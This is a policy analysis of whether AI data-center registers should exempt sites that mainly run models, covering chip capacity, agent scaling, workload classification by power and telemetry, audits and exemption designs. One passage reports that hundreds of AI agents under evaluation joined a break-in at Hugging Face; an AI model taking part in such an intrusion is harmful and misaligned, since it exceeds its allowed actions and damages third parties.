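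A site with 100,000 H20s would have an installed capacity of only 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. An owner would need about 676,000 H20s to reach the 2024 threshold, so a capacity rule already treats sites more leniently if their chips perform fewer operations per second, even without an exemption for inference. H20s can still train models, though more slowly than the same number of H100s. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H20s would perform 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and reach 10²⁶ in about six and a half months.

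A legislator might try to define an inference chip as one with a low ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. On 16-bit numbers, the H20 can perform 37 operations for each byte it reads from memory, and the H100 can perform 295. Any cut-off between those figures would classify the H20 as an inference chip, although it is a weakened general-purpose chip. Google designed its TPU 8i for inference, but if the chip runs at a quarter of its 4-bit speed on 16-bit numbers, its ratio is about 294, and almost any such cut-off would classify it as a general-purpose chip.

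Export controls are another reason to doubt that such a class would last. NVIDIA designed the H20 to fit US limits on sales to China (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The Trump administration stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again about three months later. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider licenses case by case for the much faster H200 and for less advanced chips (Federal Register, 2026). Eligible chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and must already be on sale in the United States.

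Few H200s reached China. In July, a US official told Congress that the quantity was very small (quoted in Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). On November 17, NVIDIA announced that it would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

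In less than two years, the US government changed its limits on acceptable chips several times, and NVIDIA had designed a chip to meet an earlier limit. Chip makers would have the same incentive if a domestic register exempted hardware below some measure of training ability. The January rule's limit on memory bandwidth matters because a rule based only on arithmetic performance can miss a chip that is slow at training models but fast at running them.

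### The cost of turning customers away

A supporter of exemption can accept all this and reply, with some justification, that owners will not repurpose chips that customers are paying to use. Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 costs about $2.60 an hour, in line with rental rates. Diverting 100,000 of them from a service to training for 33 days, long enough to reach 10²⁶ operations, would use 79 million chip-hours worth about $206 million. The lost sales could be much larger. DeepSeek calculated that charging its highest price for every token would have earned it $562,027 in a day on chips that cost $87,072 to rent. That is almost $13 per chip-hour, or about $1 billion in lost sales over the 33 days. DeepSeek's real revenue was substantially lower, partly because many of its users paid nothing.

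Training at night costs an owner far less than renting chips if its own chips would otherwise be idle. In the example with 30% of the chips, a year of nights uses 88 million chip-hours, which would cost $228 million to rent. But the owner has already paid for the chips, and the extra electricity would cost at most $9 million at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The true cost lies between these figures and depends on what else the owner could sell at night. DeepSeek offers night-time discounts, and Ant Group sells batch jobs that can wait for hours. The more of this work an owner finds, the fewer chips it can spare for training.

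The reply also assumes that the owner loses money when chips switch from inference to training, which often isn't true of a cloud company. A tenant that rents 100,000 chips pays the same whether it serves users or trains a model, so the cloud company has no financial reason to object. The tenant could lose its own customers' payments, but it may have other chips to serve them with.

Some developers will also think a new model is worth the lost revenue. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, when it could have used more chips to serve its customers. The $206 million is modest compared with that. A government that controls a data center, or a group that has secretly gained access to one, may not care about the revenue.

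The economic reply is stronger when demand is high. In October 2025, Microsoft told investors that demand exceeded supply across its workloads even as it added capacity. An owner in that position has few idle chips and good reasons to keep customers happy. But this can change quickly if a competitor releases a better model and users leave, because the owner then has spare chips and an urgent need for a new model of its own.

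## Whether running models at scale is itself a reason to register

A data center that never trains models could still concern a regulator if running them at scale carries its own risks. The first premise of the case for exemption excludes this concern by limiting registration's purpose to warning of dangerous new models. Governments have not always limited their attention to training. For example, the notice for the 2026 US export rule mentions running advanced models as well as training them. Extra inference capacity could add to risk by letting a model work longer on each task, an operator run more copies at once, or a developer's agents do research on the next model. A capacity threshold measures the size of a data center, and not all of these effects depend on size.

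### Longer work on each task

Even with fixed weights, a model can do more if it may use more tokens, up to a point. An agent trying to break into a computer can run a command, read the error message and try something else. It can also start over several times, and one success is enough. All of this uses tokens, and the agent fails if it runs out before it succeeds.

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how the limit on tokens per task affects performance on cybersecurity exercises. It estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve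 about 8% of the exercises. In a longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million.

AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs follows a power law in the length of the task, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens. An agent uses millions of tokens on work that would take a human an hour, and billions on a week's work.

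The gains vary widely between subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Each model made ten attempts at every task.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Extended limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
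| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Results varied widely between models within the two large averages, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The gains in software are small partly because the usual token limits there are already high. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual limit, by contrast, is very low, yet using hundreds of times as many tokens made almost no difference.

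AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. Attackers can usually check, because they can see whether they have got in. McFadyen and colleagues also drew on tests of ten models on 71 cybersecurity exercises. All ten were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

More tokens may help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised agents' success on offensive security tasks, though unevenly. On the defensive tasks, a fairly cheap run got the top score, and spending more didn't meaningfully improve results. One defensive benchmark doesn't settle the question, and defenders can also use offensive agents to find vulnerabilities in their own systems.

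Using more computation to run a model can replace some training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who spends 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of computation on each request can train with about 100 times less and get the same performance. With that extra computation, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶. The estimate is only a rough guide because the experiments behind it were not designed to measure this trade. If it is roughly right, a regulator that looks only for large training runs will miss some capable systems.

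None of this requires a large data center, however. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s generate 50 million tokens per second, or 500 per chip. An attempt that uses 50 million tokens therefore takes at most about 28 chip-hours, and probably much less, because many of those tokens are text the agent rereads. At the same efficiency, one server with eight H100s could complete about seven attempts a day. A small server would probably be less efficient, but even at a tenth of the speed it would finish an attempt in a day and a half. The AISI results are good evidence that regulators should care how people run models, but they only weakly support registering large sites in particular, because a capable attacker would not need one.

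### More copies at once

A large site can do something a single server cannot, which is to run very many agents at the same time. If each agent generates 50 tokens per second, the example site can run

50 million ÷ 50 = 1 million agents at once.

Each agent would produce 50 tokens, or about 37 words, per second. That is roughly six times the 380 words per minute that Epoch AI assumes for human thought.

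The total could easily be ten times lower or several times higher. Utilization varies widely in serving, as the earlier calculations showed, and newer chips are better at serving models. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200s, a more recent NVIDIA chip, generates about 400,000 tokens per second when running the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6 on requests of 8,000 tokens. With requests of 128,000 tokens, more typical of agents on long tasks, the output is about 40 times lower. If a GB200 runs a quarter as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 4-bit numbers, a cluster at the 2024 proposal's threshold would have 40,000 GB200s.

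| Site with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second | Tokens per second | Agents at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s at 10% utilization | 50 million | 1 million |
| The same at 0.6% | 3 million | 60,000 |
| The same at 25% | 125 million | 2.5 million |
| 40,000 GB200s, short requests | 222 million | 4.4 million |
| 40,000 GB200s, long requests | 5.6 million | 110,000 |

The rows use different models, so they show a plausible range and are not a fair comparison of the chips.

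One agent also does not necessarily do the work of one person. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that AI can already do. One of its methods starts from software tasks that take a human an hour, on which GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. The example site generates 4.3 trillion tokens a day, so by this measure it could do the daily work of 540,000 to 5.4 million people.

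Running more copies of a model adds to risk most directly when the work divides into separate pieces. Someone with a million agents can probe a million computers at once, or send fraudulent messages to a million people. More copies can also help against a single target, but only if each attempt has some chance of success. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a hundred independent attempts will succeed at least once 63% of the time, and a thousand almost always will.

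The returns from more computation on a single hard problem fall off quickly. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial agent systems up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems and rated the solutions on the Elo scale used in chess. They proved that keeping the best of many independent attempts gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in the number of attempts. If one person makes ten attempts and another makes one, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best, so the first person wins ten times out of 11, which is what a 400-point lead means. Because the rating reflects only how often one solution beats another, the improvement itself may be tiny.

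Splitting the tokens among more sessions does not always help either. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues found that three sessions sharing 100 million tokens scored 264 points more than one long session and 355 points more than ten short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped least on tasks such as software engineering, where an agent changes files and builds on its earlier steps. A million copies would probably be most dangerous if each worked on a different target.

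Large groups of agents can also do harm that their operator did not intend. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Of the three effects, this one gives the best reason to register large inference sites, because a site with more chips can run more agents. Epoch AI found that capacity to run agents is growing faster than total computing capacity, so a site just under a fixed capacity threshold can run more agents each year. But serious harm could begin far below the threshold, since at ten agents per H100, a thousand agents need only about 100 chips. An operator could also divide a million agents among hundreds of small sites, because agents working on separate targets hardly need to communicate,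 whereas the chips in a large training run constantly exchange data. Site capacity is therefore a poorer guide to how many agents someone can run than to how large a model someone can train.

### Agents that do AI research

A lab's own agents may help produce its next model by designing experiments, writing training code and interpreting the results, even at a site whose chips never train anything. There is limited direct evidence that they speed up research. Two of the four benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used involve this kind of work. In one, agents try to improve machine learning methods and are scored on how well the improvements carry over to other settings. In the other, they try to write faster code for AI chips. All four systems kept improving on both as they used more tokens, up to 100 million. Across all four benchmarks combined, though, every system eventually gained less than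 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so starting afresh would have been a better use of the tokens. In a programming contest, agents stopped making much progress within a day, while the best human contestants improved for several days and overtook them.

These results show that models can make more progress on automatically scored research tasks by using more tokens. They do not show how much sooner a company would finish its next model, because researchers also have to choose what to work on and judge work that no program can grade. OpenAI's use of its coding agent to write faster code for the Jalapeño chip is closer to real development, but it was one engineering job.

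Forecasters expect much larger effects. Epoch AI points out that 7 million digital workers would far outnumber the roughly 10,000 employees of the leading AI labs, and that AI progress could accelerate substantially if most of those workers did AI research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. The copies would use only 6% of the company's computing power, and research experiments would use 35%. These projections depend on the scenario's assumptions about future progress and are not evidence of what agents can do now.

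The split between 6% and 35% is still useful for thinking about registration. If experiments take almost six times as much computation as the agents that design them, the experiments are the larger thing to look for. Most of them involve training, so a register of training sites would probably include the site where they run. It would not show the site running the agents, but the state would already know that the company was doing large-scale AI research. An exemption would hide more if the experiments were small and spread over many sites below the threshold, because the site running the agents might then be the project's only large site.

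### Inference in proposals for compute rules

Two works from 2025 take different views of whether rules based on computing power should count inference. Caputo (2025) wrote *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* when some researchers thought that the gains from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, were running out. If developers improved their systems through inference instead, rules that counted only training would cover less and less of what mattered. Caputo suggests that regulators could count all the computation used to develop and deploy a model. Cloud companies would track inference and report it when it exceeded the model's training computation by a set amount, unless the user was trusted or had authorization.

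He acknowledges that this would be more intrusive than looking for large training runs, since someone would have to find out what the computation was for. He also concedes that it might not work, because dangerous uses may not need unusual amounts of computation.

This second problem seems serious. Suppose a model took 10²⁶ operations to train and each token takes 2 × 10¹¹. A customer would have to use 500 trillion tokens for inference to equal training. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. At that rate, a large company could reach 500 trillion in about eight months of ordinary work. An attack that uses 50 million tokens takes 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of the amount needed to match training. If the rule added up all customers' use of a model, any popular model would eventually pass the limit.

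The other work is a study by Erben and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The study does not represent the Commission's position. Erben and colleagues place techniques that use more inference to get better answers outside the scope of thresholds aimed at developers, because these techniques would be adopted "downstream", after the developer has finished the model. But they would count the techniques when a developer builds them into training, and they add that combining training and inference computation could be useful in other contexts.

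The same study also suggests that regulators could keep a map of large computing clusters, with their sizes and owners. The aim is to find companies that could have trained a large model without declaring it, which fits the first premise of the case for exemption. Yet the study does not suggest leaving inference sites off the map. This is consistent, because regulators can exclude inference when they measure a model and still count every chip when they list the places where someone could train one.

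Pistillo and Villalobos propose a third approach, which would count only unusually heavy inference on a single request. If the extra computation gave a model the abilities of one above the training threshold, the law would treat it as above the threshold. This targets capability more precisely than counting all inference. But they doubt that regulators could enforce it for mathematics and coding, where extra computation continues to bring gains for longer and regulators would have to watch hundreds of smaller models. The approach also does not help classify sites, because a site's capacity does not determine how much computation it spends on each request.

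### The case for regulating developers instead

Opponents of registering inference sites can accept most of this evidence and still object that it concerns models and their users, whereas a register lists buildings. Most inference is ordinary work. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone generates around 130 million output tokens per second, many of them for summaries of search results. The example site could use all 50 million of its tokens per second for the same purpose. The site's size alone would give officials no reason to suspect anything, and such a suspicion would usually be mistaken.

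The risk also depends heavily on which model a site runs. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, one recent model's time horizon increased from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, compared with 14 hours for the newest models. In the 20-hour exercise, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving before it reached the limit, apparently because the rest was beyond its ability. Running that model on more chips would only allow more attempts at things it could not do. Two sites with identical hardware can therefore present very different risks, but a basic register would record them identically.

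Developers are in a better position to deal with this than the owner of a data center that rents out chips, who may not know which models its tenants run. Developers can test a model with large token budgets before releasing it, limit how much each customer uses, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. If customers can reach a model only through its developer, these measures work wherever the chips are. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. There are also few such developers. Erben and colleagues recommend setting the training threshold so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to examine closely.

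This is a convincing argument for giving priority to developers. A government with the staff to do only one would probably learn more about the risks of inference by testing models than by listing sites. The argument is less convincing for an exemption, because a one-page registration takes so little work that a government can easily do both.

Duties on developers also have gaps. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, the developer can no longer limit the model's use or close an account. A foreign developer may be beyond the regulator's reach. In these cases, the people who control the chips may be the only ones who can stop the model from running.

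If tests showed that a freely available model was dangerous mainly when someone ran hundreds of thousands of copies, officials could use a register to see which sites were large enough to do so and whom to call at each one. An exemption for inference would leave out the sites best equipped to run that many copies. Even without the exemption, the register would not help against a thousand agents on 100 rented chips, or a million agents spread across small sites. Officials would also need a separate legal power to make an owner answer questions or shut anything down.

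The purpose written into the law could decide whether officials may use the register to trace existing models. If the law says the register is only for warning of new models, an owner could object to that use. Legislators who want the register to serve both purposes would have to say so, and they would then be rejecting the first premise of the case for exemption, that the register is only for warning of new models.

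## Whether a regulator can tell inference from training

If legislators use the register only to warn of dangerous new models, and exempt data centers that mainly run AI models, officials will have to decide which sites qualify. The third premise of the case for exemption is that they can do so correctly and at a tolerable cost. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how governments could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, describes "a large leap" from locating a data center to learning what its owner does with it.

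### Six kinds of evidence

Officials could use evidence ranging from the owner's statement to readings from individual chips. The table lists these sources roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Evidence | Who already holds it | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's declaration | The owner | Little, if it gives only a percentage |
| Building and network plans | The owner, builders and equipment suppliers | The site's layout and security |
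| Billing and customer records | The cloud company and its customers | Who the customers are and how much they rent |
| Power use over time | The owner and, in less detail, the power company | How busy the site is at any moment |
| Network traffic | The operator | Who communicates with whom and, if inspectors read the contents, users' text |
| Readings from the chips | The operator, if it collects them | How customers' jobs run and, in some cases, details of their models |

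An honest owner can still make an incorrect declaration, because a cloud company does not always know what its customers are running. The 2024 paper *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Fist and colleagues, suggests that cloud companies collect declarations from their largest customers, check them with automated tools and follow up doubtful cases.

Building and network plans show what kind of work a site could handle. A site without fast links between servers is unlikely to host a large training run, and a site with only inference chips would be even easier to classify. In 2024, Heim and colleagues treated tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network as a sign of training. That sign is weaker now because companies such as DeepSeek also use fast networks to serve large models.

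Billing records show which chips a customer rented and for how long, and they are hard for the customer to falsify. They are useful for ruling out large training runs. A customer that rented 5,000 H100s for 90 days could have performed at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations, even at the chips' theoretical maximum speed for 8-bit numbers, so it cannot have completed a run of 10²⁶. With 100,000 chips the limit is twenty times higher, so such a run is possible, but the bill is the same whether the customer trained a model or served one. Erben and colleagues likewise conclude that these records give only an upper bound on the size of a training run. They add that the records are less useful when the developer and the cloud company are closely integrated, because no independent company then holds the bill.

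Power use can show whether chips are training a model or running one. The power use of a large training run rises and falls about once a second, whereas inference has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive at different times and vary in length. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter needs to take at least two readings a second to pick up the cycle, so a monthly electricity bill can't show it.

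Training and inference also produce different network traffic. Training servers exchange gradients with each other before every update but need little data from outside, while a serving site constantly receives requests and returns answers. In the earlier training example, each server sent 25 gigabytes of gradients about every two and a half seconds, or 10 gigabytes per second. The serving site's 50 million tokens per second, at four bytes each, come to only 0.2 gigabytes per second for the whole site. But heavy internal traffic does not prove that a site is training a model, because servers that share one large model also exchange a lot of data during inference. Operators already measure traffic to maintain their networks, and they can measure its volume without reading its contents.

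The chips report their power draw, temperature, memory use and level of activity. Unlike inference, training includes an optimizer update, which changes the model's weights. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the chip's power draw dips briefly during it. The customer's code and data would be better evidence than any of these readings, but cloud companies do not normally inspect them, and Heim and colleagues reject a rule requiring them to.

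### Two assessments and four experiments

Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies can probably infer the type and size of a large workload from information they mostly already have. Six cloud companies told them in interviews that providers often collect readings from clusters and servers to improve their services. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists how to reliably classify workloads as training, inference or neither among the field's unsolved research questions.

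The two papers share three authors and disagree less than they seem to. The first calls it "likely feasible" to detect large-scale pretraining and inference. The second says methods are needed that protect customers' privacy and stay reliable as hardware, software and algorithms change. An exemption needs methods closer to that second standard, because misclassifying a data center has legal consequences. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, and that laboratory tests use a narrower range of software and hardware than real data centers do.

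Four experiments from 2026 provide better evidence than was available earlier. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari) used the counters built into NVIDIA's chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson) both used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. The fourth, by Kimpson and colleagues, simulated the power draw of a whole facility.

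| Experiment | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight chips at a time | 98.2% accuracy; caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings of one H200, with 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy on language models the classifier had not seen |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 | Caught all 188 scored periods of training; one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work |
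| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated five-minute power readings | Caught at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate |

These are good results, and some of them should carry over to new equipment. When Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier without data from one GPU model, it still correctly identified more than 99% of the work on that model. However, all nine models were NVIDIA's, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier would work on Google's TPUs. The operator's own software also reads the counters, so a regulator could rely on them only if the hardware protected them from tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes the similar point that hardware-backed readings give more confidence that a report comes from the chips in question.

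Kimpson took a different approach, which suits a system of declarations. An inspector first records the chip doing its permitted work, and the monitor later flags anything that looks different. The monitor needs no examples of training, but the recordings must be honest and cover all the permitted work. When they covered only text generation, the monitor flagged an idle chip 99.97% of the time.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data to estimate a rate reliably, but if each of 100,000 chips produced false alarms at that rate, the site would have about 11,000 an hour. A regulator would have to combine readings from many chips before acting.

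The facility study does combine them, since one meter covers the whole site. With a 1% chance of a false alarm every five minutes, an honest site would still cause about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this by accumulating evidence over many readings, and had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. The main limitation is their simulation, because they based the training part on published measurements but built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real power data. Measurements from whole facilities are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot easily do better.

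### Reinforcement learning and mixed clusters

None of the four experiments includes reinforcement learning among its main categories of training. This is a serious gap, because generating rollouts counts as training under the rule that Erben and colleagues propose, yet chips generating rollouts should produce readings much like those of chips answering customers. Kimpson counts a five-second recording as training only if it contains a complete optimizer update. A test using that definition could correctly find no updates on a chip that the proposed rule counts as training.

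The affected share could be large. In the earlier example with four rollouts for every one used, generation took 84% of the accelerator-hours. To recognize rollouts, officials would need to know where the outputs went or how often the chips received new weights. The most direct source for either is the customer's software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that classifiers depend on training and inference staying distinct, and that the two may converge.

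Some ordinary inference also resembles training. Kimpson and colleagues note that servers dedicated to reading prompts or processing large batches of documents may repeat the same steps in unison, producing a power cycle similar to that of training. A company that summarizes legal archives overnight could then look like a developer training a model.

An exempt site may be allowed to do some training, so officials need to know how much it does. The facility method can't measure this at a mixed site because the meter adds all the jobs together. It can detect a cycle, but not which job caused it or how large that job is. Readings from individual chips could provide an estimate of the share of inference. Suppose the cut-off is 75% inference and a site's true share is 76%. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the site would appear to be at 74% and would lose its exemption. Officials could correct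 for this if they knew the error rates at that site, but those depend on what the site runs.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose 200 sites claim the exemption and 10 of them are training large models. A test that catches 95% of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 190 would raise, on average, 9.5 correct alarms and 19 false ones. Only a third of the alarms would be correct, even though the test is fairly accurate, because honest sites outnumber the others 19 to 1.

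The next table applies the rates from two of the experiments to the same 200 sites. This generously assumes that rates from a few chips or a simulation hold for real data centers, which nobody has shown.

| Test | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 10% | 9.5 | 19 | 33% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's rates | 9.9 | 5.8 | 63% |
| Kimpson and colleagues' rates | 9.6 | 1.9 | 83% |

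In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97% of the alarms were correct, because about 62% of the runs were training. Only 5% of the 200 sites train, so only 63% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. If only two sites trained, perhaps because penalties had deterred the others, fewer than one in ten alarms from the first test in the table would be correct.

Repeating the test can make a false alarm more likely. If officials ran the first test every week and its errors were independent, an honest site would have a 99.6% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The errors would probably not be independent, because the same sites, such as those that process documents in bulk, would set off the alarm repeatedly while others never did. An alarm can justify questioning the owner, but it would be a poor reason to withdraw an exemption or impose a fine.

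### Proving an exemption and registering

Under the short annual duty described earlier, an inspector can check the owner's chip count against invoices and by visiting the building. To prove that the site is inference-dominated, the owner must show how the chips were used. For a site with 100,000 chips, that means accounting for 216 million accelerator-hours over 90 days. The best evidence is the kind listed in the lower rows of the first table, which hold the confidential information.

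Supporters of exemption want to spare inference sites an unnecessary disclosure. The central difficulty with the third premise is that checking whether a site qualifies may require it to disclose far more. Customer records would show a competitor which companies rent from whom. Detailed physical readings could be worse, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which such signals revealed the design and weights of models and even users' text. Their probe also requires physical access to the hardware, and they expect a regulator would have to monitor it continuously on site.

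Technology could narrow the difference. Rahman and Tajdari point out that their counters expose no code, weights or training data, and a regulator could arrange to receive only the classifier's result. Heim and colleagues hope that secure areas within chips will let customers prove a single fact about a workload while keeping the rest secret, though in 2024 nobody had fully tested this in commercial use. An owner could also make the site easier to check by keeping training and inference in separate clusters. Companies already face a similar choice under the 2026 export rule, and Morrison Foerster advises those with several sites to consider using separate capacity to serve customers from the listed countries. But with separate clusters, the owner would lose the flexibility to move chips to whichever use needs them.

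A supporter can also reply that the exemption is optional, so owners who dislike the checks can register instead. That answers any complaint about unfairness, but it leaves the exemption with little value, because an owner who objects to disclosing a chip count is unlikely to prefer disclosing customer records.

### Declarations backed by audits

A regulator would not need to monitor every site. Tax authorities accept most returns as filed, audit a small fraction and penalize false ones. A regulator could likewise accept owners' declarations, require them to keep records and inspect a random sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that verification in other fields often relies on sampling, although sampling can miss small violations. In a given year, most honest owners would then disclose only the percentage of their computing used to run models.

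Random audits alone would find few violators. If officials audited 20 of the 200 sites each year, they would examine, on average, one of the 10 that train models. If they instead audited the 28 sites flagged by a classifier, they would reach nine or ten violators, even though about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. Auditing 28 sites at random would reach only one or two. But to use the classifier, officials would first have to collect readings from all 200 sites, which would sacrifice much of the privacy that sampling was meant to protect.

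Audits would also depend on good records, because a training run of two to four months could end before inspectors arrived. Tax authorities can compare a return with reports from employers and banks. For a rented data center, officials could similarly compare the cloud company's records with its customer's, but a developer that owns its data center has no cloud company whose records could be checked against its own. Erben and colleagues suggest also checking training runs by estimating the computation from the energy used and comparing it with the developer's figure. They consider this practical but concede that it cannot reliably expose fraud, because all the inputs may come from the same company.

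Penalties would work well against owners who only want to avoid paperwork. With a one-in-ten chance of an audit, a $10,000 fine has an expected cost of $1,000, more than the $760 a large site would save by not filing the annual page. Penalties would work less well against an owner determined to hide a large training run. At the Data Center Oversight Act's maximum of $1 million a day, and with the same chance of an audit, a 33-day run would carry an expected fine of $3.3 million. Renting the chips for that run would cost about $206 million, so the owner might treat the fine as a minor expense.

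## Forms an exemption could take

The form of an exemption determines how much officials know about a site before an undisclosed training run begins, and how much paperwork honest owners have to do. No wording will stop an owner who would rather risk a few million dollars in fines than disclose a run.

### Six designs

Suppose a law requires owners to register sites with an installed capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. On the full form, owners give the site's location, a contact, the number and type of chips, and the installed capacity, then answer questions about training plans, safety tests and the protection of model weights. If an exemption depends on a site being inference-dominated, suppose that inference must take up at least 80% of the site's working accelerator-hours in every rolling 90-day period, and that generating rollouts counts as training.

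| Design | Who files the full form | What officials learn about an inference site | What its owner must prove | What ends the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Every owner above the threshold | Everything on the full form | The chip count | Not applicable |
| Full exemption | Owners of sites that are not inference-dominated | Nothing | The inference share, if officials ask | A share below 80% |
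| Declaration with change-of-use notice | Owners who cannot declare that a site is inference-dominated | That it exists, and when it is about to start a large training run | Nothing at first, but the share in an audit | A large run or a share below 80% |
| Short form for inference | Owners of sites that are not inference-dominated | Location, contact, chips and capacity | The chip count, and the share in an audit | A share below 80% |
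| Hardware exemption | Owners whose chips suited to training exceed the threshold | Everything if it has such chips, otherwise nothing | Which chips it has | New chips, or evidence that the old ones can train |
| Listed low-risk use | Owners whose chips in all other uses exceed the threshold | Everything, unless its use is on the list | What its software is for | A switch to an unlisted use |

Some of these forms follow existing texts. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal had no exemption, on the more natural reading of its threshold. Executive Order 14110 came close to the short form, since it required reports on training only from developers of powerful models. The listed-use design borrows from the 2026 export rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems from a license requirement rather than from registration. The full exemption, the declaration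 with a notice and the hardware exemption are hypothetical designs included for comparison, not proposals from a named body.

The change-of-use notice resembles notice requirements in export law. Under the 2025 guidelines for validated companies, which CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces, some companies had to give the bureau 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. They also had to give notice of data centers they planned to build in countries they had not previously reported.

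### What each design would encourage

Without an exemption, an owner gains nothing by describing its work as inference. It can avoid the registration form only by installing fewer chips or dividing them among smaller sites, which is easier for inference than for training. But a company that only runs models would still have to answer the questions about training.

A full exemption rewards owners for raising the inference share, even if they train no less. Suppose a site uses 30,000 H100s for training and 90,000 for serving. Its inference share is 75%, so it must register. If the owner adds 30,000 chips for serving, the share rises to 80% and the site becomes exempt, although it is larger and still uses 30,000 chips for training. At 40% utilization, those training chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 98 days.

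An owner's declaration that gives the site's location and chip count is in effect a short registration form. If it leaves out both, officials cannot compare it with satellite images or invoices, and they may not know where to send an auditor.

The timing of the notice matters just as much, because a site with 120,000 H100s at 40% utilization reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days. If the notice is due within 30 days after training starts, it may arrive when the model is already finished. If it is due 30 days before training starts, officials have about 54 days before the run reaches that total. Developers would dislike revealing their plans so early, and some would give notice of runs they later cancelled. The law would also need a minimum size, such as 10²⁵ operations, so that the regulator doesn't receive too many notices about small fine-tuning jobs. An owner could then avoid giving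 notice by dividing a large run into stages of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the law would have to count training that continues from the same weights as one run.

An owner would gain little by falsely claiming to qualify for the short form, because the claim would save some hours of paperwork but would not hide the site. However, an annual form describes a site on only one date. Legislators could fix this by adding a change-of-use notice, which would require the owner to report a large training run before starting it.

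A hardware exemption is the easiest to check, because the owner has to prove only which chips it bought, not how it used them. Chip makers would have the main incentive to exploit it. They could design chips to fit the definition, as Nvidia designed the H20 to fit US export limits, so officials would have to keep reviewing the list of exempt chips.

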